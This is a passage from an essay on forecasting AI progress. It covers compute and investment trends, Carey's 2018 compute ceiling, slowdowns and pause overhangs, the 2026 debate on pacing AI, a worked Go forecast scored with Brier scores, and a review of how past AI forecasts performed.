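| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About a week |

The scores are uncertain, so some of these leads could be off by months. Two companies can also release similar models in the same week by chance. Still, leads seem to have shortened as more companies began competing. At the end of 2025, three developers were within about four months of one another on the index, and seven were within about eight months.

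Close competition makes it less likely that one company's public models will stay far ahead, but the whole group can still speed up together, as happened when everyone adopted reinforcement learning. A company can also have a larger lead in models it hasn't released. Even Christiano expected some apparent jumps from big private projects that ran for a long time before announcing anything. Forecasters should ask evaluators with access to companies how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

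*Methods not yet scaled up* are the hardest to find, because most methods that work in a small experiment never become important. The best candidates keep improving with more compute and, like the Transformer, have an advantage that grows with scale. Epoch AI suggests that a few such methods may account for much of the measured gain in software efficiency. If the largest test of a method used a thousandth of the compute a leading company could buy, the forecast should include some chance of rapid improvement once a company pays for a full-sized run.

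Forecasters can also check what a method has lacked. Reinforcement learning has helped most where computers can check the answers. If someone found a cheap, reliable way to grade tasks such as planning a research project, companies could quickly apply their existing models and processors to them. Progress on those tasks could then jump even if the overall index stayed on trend.

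## Estimating when investment will arrive and what a delay changes

A cheap, promising method causes a jump only after somebody pays to scale it up. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how likely a sponsor is to appear each year and how long the sponsor's spending can keep growing.

### The yearly chance of a sponsor

Counting how often companies have invested in similar problems gives a rough first estimate. Suppose ten comparable games have each been open to companies for 20 years, and companies have invested in four of them. That is four investments in 200 game-years, or 2% a year. If the rate stays at 2%, the chance that a company invests in a similar game within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

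The forecaster can then adjust this figure for the specific problem by listing who could afford a serious attempt and comparing its cost with what success would be worth to them. A company that sees a 30% chance of success, and values success at $200 million, can justify spending up to $60 million. Some sponsors will pay more than that for the prestige or because they like the idea, as Brunel seems to have done with the *Great Eastern*, so a cost above the commercial value makes a sponsor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

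Costs also fall over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a project that needs $30 million of computing today would need $10 million in under three years, even without better algorithms. Many more organisations can afford $10 million than $30 million, so the chance that one of them funds the project in a given year should rise.

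Hiring can be an early sign of investment, as with the computer Go specialists on DeepMind's team, but companies also hire specialists for other reasons. Suppose this kind of hiring comes before half of all entries into a field, and also happens in 5% of the years when no entry follows. A forecaster who sees such hiring should then multiply the odds of an entry by ten, which raises a 2% chance to 17%.

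Pilot results matter because investors rarely commit everything at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step. A thousandfold scale-up would then take three purchases, and a good result from the first would make the second more likely.

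The time between steps depends on the hardware. A company that already owns enough processors can reassign them, and outsiders may not notice. A new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how satellite images and permits reveal the construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a public database of companies' staff, funding and compute spending. So forecasters get the most warning of the largest projects and much less of a project the size of AlphaGo.

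### A ceiling calculated in 2018

Spending can grow faster than chips improve only until budgets, chips or power run out. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when this would happen. OpenAI had just found that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, which is slightly more than tenfold a year. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets. The time left is

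years = log₁₀(largest affordable cost / current cost) / (g − p)

where *g* is the yearly growth in compute and *p* the yearly growth in performance per dollar, both in factors of ten.

Carey put the cost of the largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. A technology company might spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The American government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. With these figures, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government for 4.5 to 5.5 years. Carey's own estimates were slightly longer, at 3.5 to 4.5 years and 5 to 6 years, because of a small error in converting the growth rates. Specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would have added three or four years, so Carey set an outer limit of ten years.

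At about the same time, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, but it didn't last nearly that long. If it had continued until companies reached Carey's ceiling in 2022, the largest experiment would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 in 2025, used less than half as many, about 5 × 10²⁶. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew by an average of only 2.8-fold a year.

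Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and had warned that it might stop early. But it didn't stop because budgets had reached $20 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on all its cloud computing in 2025, so none of its training runs could have cost $20 billion by then.

Carey's ceiling also turned out to be too low as a guide to what companies would spend on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That sum covers research and serving customers as well as training, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of one experiment. Still, Carey based the ceiling on existing research budgets and didn't account for the revenue and investment that successful AI products would bring in. A forecaster who uses a ceiling like this should recalculate it whenever the sponsor's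 income changes.

### Spending and compute in 2026

Current trends are slower than the one Carey studied but still very fast. The first four figures below come from Epoch AI's trends page, and the last two from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| AI chips' performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |
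| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

Larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Companies' total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. Even so, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies weren't buying enough to meet demand. More money can't always increase supply quickly. In 2025, for example, chip production was short of memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins chips together), according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

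Training compute has also grown because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but this may end soon. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and predicts that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

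OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the world's supply of AI compute for long. They had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. With chips improving by 49% a year, quadrupling compute annually would require investment to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because flat spending would still add chips each year and researchers could keep improving their methods.

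### When compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, which improves with the compute spent on experiments. When growth is steady,

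growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the return to research. A slowdown therefore hurts progress twice, through less training and fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

The model requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line across four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

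They then applied OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in their test is real, the delays get longer, and AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

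The model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research labour. Including human researchers makes little difference, as halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research might matter far more, and Whitfill and colleagues say their results hold only until AI can speed up its own development without more compute. METR has since concluded that AI assistance is probably accelerating progress at Anthropic, so the assumption that AI can't yet do this looks less safe than it did in 2025.

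A forecaster can use the same equation to estimate how progress slows after a scale-up ends. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If its budget stopped growing, its compute would rise only as fast as chips improved, by 49% a year, and the horizon would grow at 29% of its old rate. The horizon would then double every two years instead of every seven months. After four years it would be about four times as long, compared with 116 times under the old trend. So a forecaster who steepens a trend because investment has arrived should also estimate when that investment will stop growing.

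### A pause as delayed investment

If governments banned large training runs for a few years, they would delay investment but might not remove the reasons for it. This could create a pause overhang, with developers investing as much in the few months after the ban as they would otherwise have invested over several years. Opponents of a pause worry that this rapid catch-up would leave less time to study each new generation of models and adapt to it.

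This argument works only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can make up the lost progress, according to Zach Stein-Perlman in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Developers might return to the path they would have followed without a pause, or resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. Developers learn from each large training run, so one that uses 10²⁸ operations will go better if they did one with 10²⁷ a year earlier. During a pause they also miss out on the revenue, staff and research tools that better models would have brought them.

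Better algorithms might accumulate even if hardware didn't. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that a cap on compute would push researchers to look for efficiency gains they now neglect. Some of those gains might also work at large scale, and developers could use them as soon as the cap ended. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats this backlog of software improvements as the overhang that matters most for the speed of a later takeoff. But a strict cap would make it hard to find algorithms that help mainly at large scale, like the most valuable ones in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

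A pause would probably reduce investment in chips as well. At the current growth rate, training compute would have grown 25-fold in two years. Even if chips kept improving at the usual pace, the same budget would buy only 2.2 times as much compute after a two-year pause, which is about a quarter of the missed doublings. The rest would have to come from larger budgets, and investors might not keep building data centres for models that nobody could legally train.

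Some people have used the overhang argument to call for faster AI development. If the best AI systems always need most of the world's hardware, nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI that used a large share of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster AIs run. Training can also take far more hardware than running the finished model, so an overhang could appear as soon as training ended. And they doubt that building smarter AIs as fast as possible would help anyone learn to make them safe.

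These are good reasons to doubt that racing would prevent an overhang, but they don't rule out that a pause would make one larger. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more hardware. This is a fair criticism of Altman, and it suggests that racing can add to the stock of hardware it was supposed to use up. But we can't infer from it how quickly developers would catch up after a pause.

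### Parallels in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger checked several hundred graphs for a technology that had stopped improving for outside reasons, such as war or regulation, and then caught up quickly because its inputs had improved in the meantime. He found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the gap. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people were willing to spend much on the record, so this is also a neglected problem. With more money, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

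Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, with a pause followed by a return to the old trend. But the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, so it isn't evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

A commenter suggested warships as another example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major powers' fleets, and the United States built ships very quickly during the Second World War. By the commenter's count, which gives small escort carriers less weight, its carrier fleet grew about eightfold in four years. Heninger then found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian convinced him that the data were unreliable, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. The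 war also explains the shipbuilding more simply, since America would have built many ships even if there had been no treaty.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a major customer. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

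His search is weaker evidence than you'd expect from the number of graphs. Very few technologies have gone through a pause that was imposed from outside and then fully lifted, so most of the graphs couldn't have shown an overhang even if overhangs always followed such pauses. The search does suggest that a temporary, fully reversed ban would be unusual, but it gives much less information about what would happen after one.

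### A two-year pause

Suppose the best AI system scores 174 on an index that normally rises by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A two-year pause would leave the best system 28 points below where it would otherwise have been. In this example, any catch-up happens in the first year after the pause, on top of the usual 14 points.

| | No pause | Full catch-up | Half catch-up | No catch-up |
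|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 2 years | 202 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| Gain in the third year | 14 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| Score after 3 years | 216 | 216 | 202 | 188 |
| Time until the score reaches 188 | 12 months | 28 months | 30 months | 36 months |
| Time spent between 188 and 216 | 24 months | 8 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Lasting delay | n/a | None | 1 year | 2 years |

If systems become dangerous at a score of 188, a pause with full catch-up delays the danger by 16 months. But people have only eight months, instead of two years, to study systems scoring between 188 and 216. With no catch-up, the pause delays the danger by two years and doesn't shorten the time for study.

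The first outcome may be worse than no pause, depending on when time is most useful. Stein-Perlman thinks time matters more for safety when AI is close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study. Ending the restrictions gradually would help preserve that time.

### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

Slowing AI development gained much more support in 2026. In July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to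 learn much from them about the dangers.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development generally. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He doesn't cite a hardware overhang as a reason.

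Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own rules, especially when Anthropic is winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were received coldly outside the company.

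Other critics want to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about China because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute.

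The overhang argument played a small part in this debate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes compute that accumulates under an international agreement as "dry tinder", which could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group considers this less of a problem for pacing within one country. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that stopping AI and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to "flatten the curve" of progress. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses "overhang" differently, to refer to overhangs created by advances in the models themselves. He thinks a slower pace would be strategically useful to the leading companies because it would give them time to reduce these overhangs.

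A pacing policy's design determines how much compute it leaves available for catching up afterwards. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if training compute stopped growing for 90 days, developers would miss only about a 1.5-fold increase.

A cap on the share of compute that companies use to improve their models could leave a larger overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit of 15% from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies would use the rest mainly to serve customers and do safety research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve its models before the cap. If the cap ended suddenly, the company could return to that share and more than quadruple the compute it uses for this work.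 That increase equals about 11 months of the usual growth in training compute.

Serving customers would still bring in revenue and give companies a reason to buy more chips, so the argument that a pause would slow chip investment is weaker for this kind of cap than for a complete halt. But the possible increase would stay at about fourfold however long the cap lasted, because the compute allowed for research would grow with companies' total supply. If governments instead fixed the maximum size of training runs, the possible increase would grow every year that companies kept adding hardware.

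## Building the forecast and scoring it

Each earlier step supplies one part of a forecast. The old trend gives a baseline date, similar problems give a yearly chance that a sponsor starts a large project, and tests of hardware, data and staff give the size of the jump. A forecaster also needs an estimate of the lag between a project's start and its first results.

These parts combine into a mixture, a weighted average over different futures. In one future no sponsor appears and performance follows the old trend. In the others a sponsor starts a project after *T* years, performance jumps once the lag has passed, and progress then continues at the old rate. Programs reach the target after

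years = the later of T + L and (G − J)/s, but never more than G/s

where G is the gap to the target, J the jump, L the lag and s the slope of the old trend. The term (G − J)/s matters when the jump can't close the gap by itself and the old trend has to cover the rest. If the yearly chance of a project is *p*, the chance that one starts within *T* years is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

### A Go forecast for the start of 2015

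Suppose that at the start of 2015 the best Go programs were 1,600 Elo below the best humans and gaining 200 Elo a year. On that trend alone, programs would catch up in eight years, at the start of 2023. Suppose also that each year there is a 15% chance that somebody starts a large project, and that such a project produces a jump of 1,000 Elo after a one-year lag.

The jump leaves 600 Elo for the old trend to cover, which takes three years in total, so programs can't catch up before 2018 however early the sponsor arrives. There is a 28% chance that a project starts in the first two years, in time for that date. The cumulative chance then climbs as later projects deliver, and it reaches one half after

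1 + ln(0.5)/ln(0.85) = 5.3 years

In the remaining 32% of futures, no project delivers within eight years, and the trend reaches the target first. Allowing for investment therefore moves the median almost three years earlier.

The next table halves and doubles each figure in turn, leaving the others alone.

| Figure | Value | Median if halved | Median if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a project | 15% | 8.0 years | 3.0 years |
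| Jump | 1,000 Elo | 5.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Lag | 1 year | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| Old trend | 200 Elo a year | 6.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Gap | 1,600 Elo | 4.0 years | 11.0 years |

Changing the estimated chance of investment moves the median date by up to five years, while changing the size of the jump hardly moves it. Any jump above about 550 Elo gives the same median, because the date then depends on when a sponsor appears. For a forecaster with extra time, finding out who might fund a Go project is therefore more useful than refining the scaling tests.

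This ranking depends on the size of the gap. If programs had been 3,200 Elo behind, a sponsor would almost certainly have arrived before the gap was small enough for one jump to close. Halving the yearly chance would then leave the median at 11 years, while halving the jump would raise it to 13.5.

### The early tail

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, in the second year of this forecast. The version above gives that outcome zero probability because it assumes a jump of exactly 1,000 Elo, which could not have closed the gap so soon. Two changes help correct this.

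The forecast can treat the jump as uncertain, with every value from 500 to 1,500 Elo equally likely. It can also allow for a project that has already started in secret. Given a one-year lag, the program that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 must have been in development before the forecast date. The last column below is based on a 20% chance that a hidden project exists and will deliver within the year.

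| Chance that programs have caught up | Fixed jump | Uncertain jump | Uncertain jump and possible hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| After 2 years | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| After 3 years | 28% | 14% | 21% |
| After 4 years | 39% | 27% | 36% |
| After 5 years | 48% | 43% | 52% |
| After 6 years | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| After 7 years | 62% | 62% | 70% |
| After 8 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
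| Median | 5.3 years | 5.4 years | 4.9 years |

The medians differ by at most half a year, but the chance of an upset in the first two years rises from zero to one in ten, so anyone planning for early arrival needs the whole table.

Each row is also a yes-or-no question, so the forecast can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Given that AlphaGo won in the second year, the three columns score 0.31, 0.36 and 0.29. The trend alone, read as a firm prediction of eight years, scores 0.75, though a trend forecast with realistic error bars would have scored better.

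Answering 50% to all eight questions would have scored 0.25, which is better than every version of the forecast. AlphaGo came earlier than even someone who expected the investment would have predicted. The version with a fixed jump also scores better than the one with an uncertain jump, even though it gave zero probability to what happened. A logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would be infinitely bad for that version, so it is worth computing both scores.

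### Which figures were available in 2015

In 2013 Grace had published the old rate of one stone a year, along with a gain of roughly 100 Elo per doubling of computation. At 100 Elo per doubling, a 1,000-Elo jump takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the hardware. Few sponsors would buy that much for a board game, so a jump that large is plausible only if a large team also improves the methods. Brundage recalled that some people in the field already thought a push by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. That was a reason to set the yearly chance fairly high.

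The gap of 1,600 Elo relies on ratings that DeepMind published in 2016, so a forecaster in early 2015 could not have used it. The best public evidence then came from handicap games, which suggested that Go programs were about four stones weaker than top professionals. At the trend of one stone a year, programs would close that gap in four years. A large project would close it sooner in only 39% of futures, so the median forecast would be four years whether or not the forecaster allowed for a possible sponsor. The choice between measuring the gap in stones or in Elo would have affected the forecast more than any assumption about investment.

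The 15% chance, the lag and the size of the jump are illustrative. Anyone choosing them today knows that a sponsor did arrive, and one event can't show that the method works in general.

### Counting investment twice

In Go, nearly all of DeepMind's spending was additional to what had produced the old trend. But companies have been raising their spending on frontier AI very quickly for years, so the trend there already includes the results. The easiest mistake to make with this method is to extend that trend and then add a jump because "companies are about to spend far more," which counts the same spending twice.

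The correction is to compare the planned increase with the usual one:

extra doublings = log₂(planned increase / usual increase over the same period)

Suppose a company says that in two years it will train a model with 100 times the compute of today's largest. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 25-fold increase over two years is normal, and only the remaining factor of four, or two doublings, is extra. If the best score on an index rises by 14 points a year and half of that comes from compute, each doubling adds about three points. The announcement then justifies adding six points to the trend, equal to five months of progress. Counting the full hundredfold increase would wrongly add 20 points, or 17 months.

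The same formula applies to a slowdown. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, it rises 6.25-fold in two years instead of 25-fold, and the forecast should drop by six points.

A forecaster can also count investment twice by including a yearly chance that a new sponsor appears. If a new company enters the field every year, the trend already reflects the average effect of newcomers, and only an unusually large one deserves its own scenario. AI assistance with research can be double-counted in the same way. If AI has been speeding up research for the past year, that year's slope already includes the speed-up, so a forecaster should add only what further assistance will contribute.

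### Models built from inputs

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that inputs will keep growing at their usual rates and yielding the same returns, but doesn't have to know what the inputs are. An input-based model makes the inputs explicit, so it can represent a surge, a slowdown or a feedback loop, but it requires a value for every growth rate and return.

Tom Davidson built the best-known early example, a compute-centric model, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. It assumes that the share of cognitive work AI can do depends on *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Some amount of effective compute is enough to automate all of this work, and a smaller amount is enough to automate a fifth of it. As AI takes over tasks in chip design and software research, hardware and algorithms improve faster. In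 the model, investment also rises more steeply once AI's economic value becomes obvious, so a forecaster who adds a separate jump in investment at that point would again be counting it twice.

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model starts from the measured trend in METR's time horizon and links it to effective compute. The modellers then estimate how long a horizon AI would need to automate coding at a leading company, and how much this automation would speed up further research. The weakest part is probably the extension to very long tasks. METR's longest tasks take people a day or two of work, so the model relies on a hypothetical version of the test with longer tasks.

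One critic objected that the recent trend might be temporary, because companies had been scaling up cheap new methods from a very low base and couldn't keep doing so. One of the modellers replied that he had allowed for this in his uncertainty about the current rate. He had assumed the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, which was slower than the latest data suggested. He also thought AI was speeding up software research by only about 10% at the time, much less than METR found at Anthropic ten months later.

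This exchange is about the same issue as double counting. The model needs an estimate of how much of a recent slope came from one-off catch-up spending, and adding equations doesn't provide one.

### How AI forecasts have done

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on a platform called Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. It came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text and released on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecast would have looked too high. The forecasters overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tests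 whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in tournaments about world events, did poorly on AI as well. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI milestones, of which three were benchmark scores and one was a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. On these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

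Both groups made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting too much progress, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

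Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes simple rules look better than they are.

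A survey by the AI Digest went better. It asked 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting fast progress, to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. These are the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
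| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

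The benchmark forecasts were good on average, although some respondents made theirs after seeing OpenAI's o3 model, which had already reached 24% on FrontierMath. The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because it started from an outdated figure from August 2024. But even with an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19 billion. That would still have been too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

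Benjamin Todd (October 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest off, with AI experts somewhat closer. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

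Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That panel includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd says AI seems to have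 solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that expected too much

The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, by Todd's count. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events have also moved a little more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research very quickly, at 70 to 90% of its pace. But the scenario's revenue figure was too low, with the largest company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

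Brundage overestimated progress too, after his article on AlphaGo. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored himself at 0.22 on the Brier scale, barely better than answering 50% throughout. Every one of his errors was a forecast of more progress than occurred. He had expected computers to match people at speech recognition on most benchmarks, and had expected an impressive result in transfer learning, which means reusing what a system learned on one task to learn another. In such cases he had trusted a few bullish experts or the general excitement about a topic. His extrapolations of trends did better. (His calculation includes a forecast that he had decided not to count, and without it he scores 0.21.)

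Some of his correct forecasts may have depended on increased computing power. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score on a set of Atari games would reach between 300 and 500% of a professional tester's score. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result he knew of with comparable resources was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped him judge the forecasts, thought all three of his predictions about Atari scores would have failed on equal computing power. Counting those three as wrong raises his Brier score to 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

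Brundage argued in 2016 that forecasters should state the hardware behind a result. His own forecasts a year later did not mention hardware, and they came true because someone bought more processors.

### Whether inputs explain the misses

If forecasters went wrong because they ignored inputs, those who considered inputs should have done better. Steinhardt's second forecast provides some evidence of this. In July 2022, after Minerva's surprising result, he forecast the following year's MATH score partly by listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. He thought a better way of combining several answers might add 8 points, further training on mathematical text about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. He expected some of these to happen and forecast a gain of around 14 points.

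The score rose by 18 points, to 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast distribution. Looking back, he attributes about 5 points to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, 2 to more data and 8 to training on worked solutions, minus 1 point because the new model was trained on less specialised mathematics. He had listed most of these factors but forgotten that larger models usually come with more data. His forecast for a second benchmark, MMLU, was also reasonable. But these are only two results, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better.

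The 2022 tournament is a more direct test because participants also forecast some inputs. Superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023. They also expected spending to grow slowly after that. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Another cited what looks like Carey's 2018 calculation to argue that companies would soon run out of money.

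Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts these forecasts into an Epoch AI model that predicts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model estimates how much compute such AI would need and then projects how spending, chips and algorithms will change.

| Source of the inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Median arrival | Model's chance by 2070 | Chance the forecasters gave directly |
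|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 34 to 91% | 2036 | 76% | n/a |
| Tournament experts | 6 to 20% | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 6 to 11% | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

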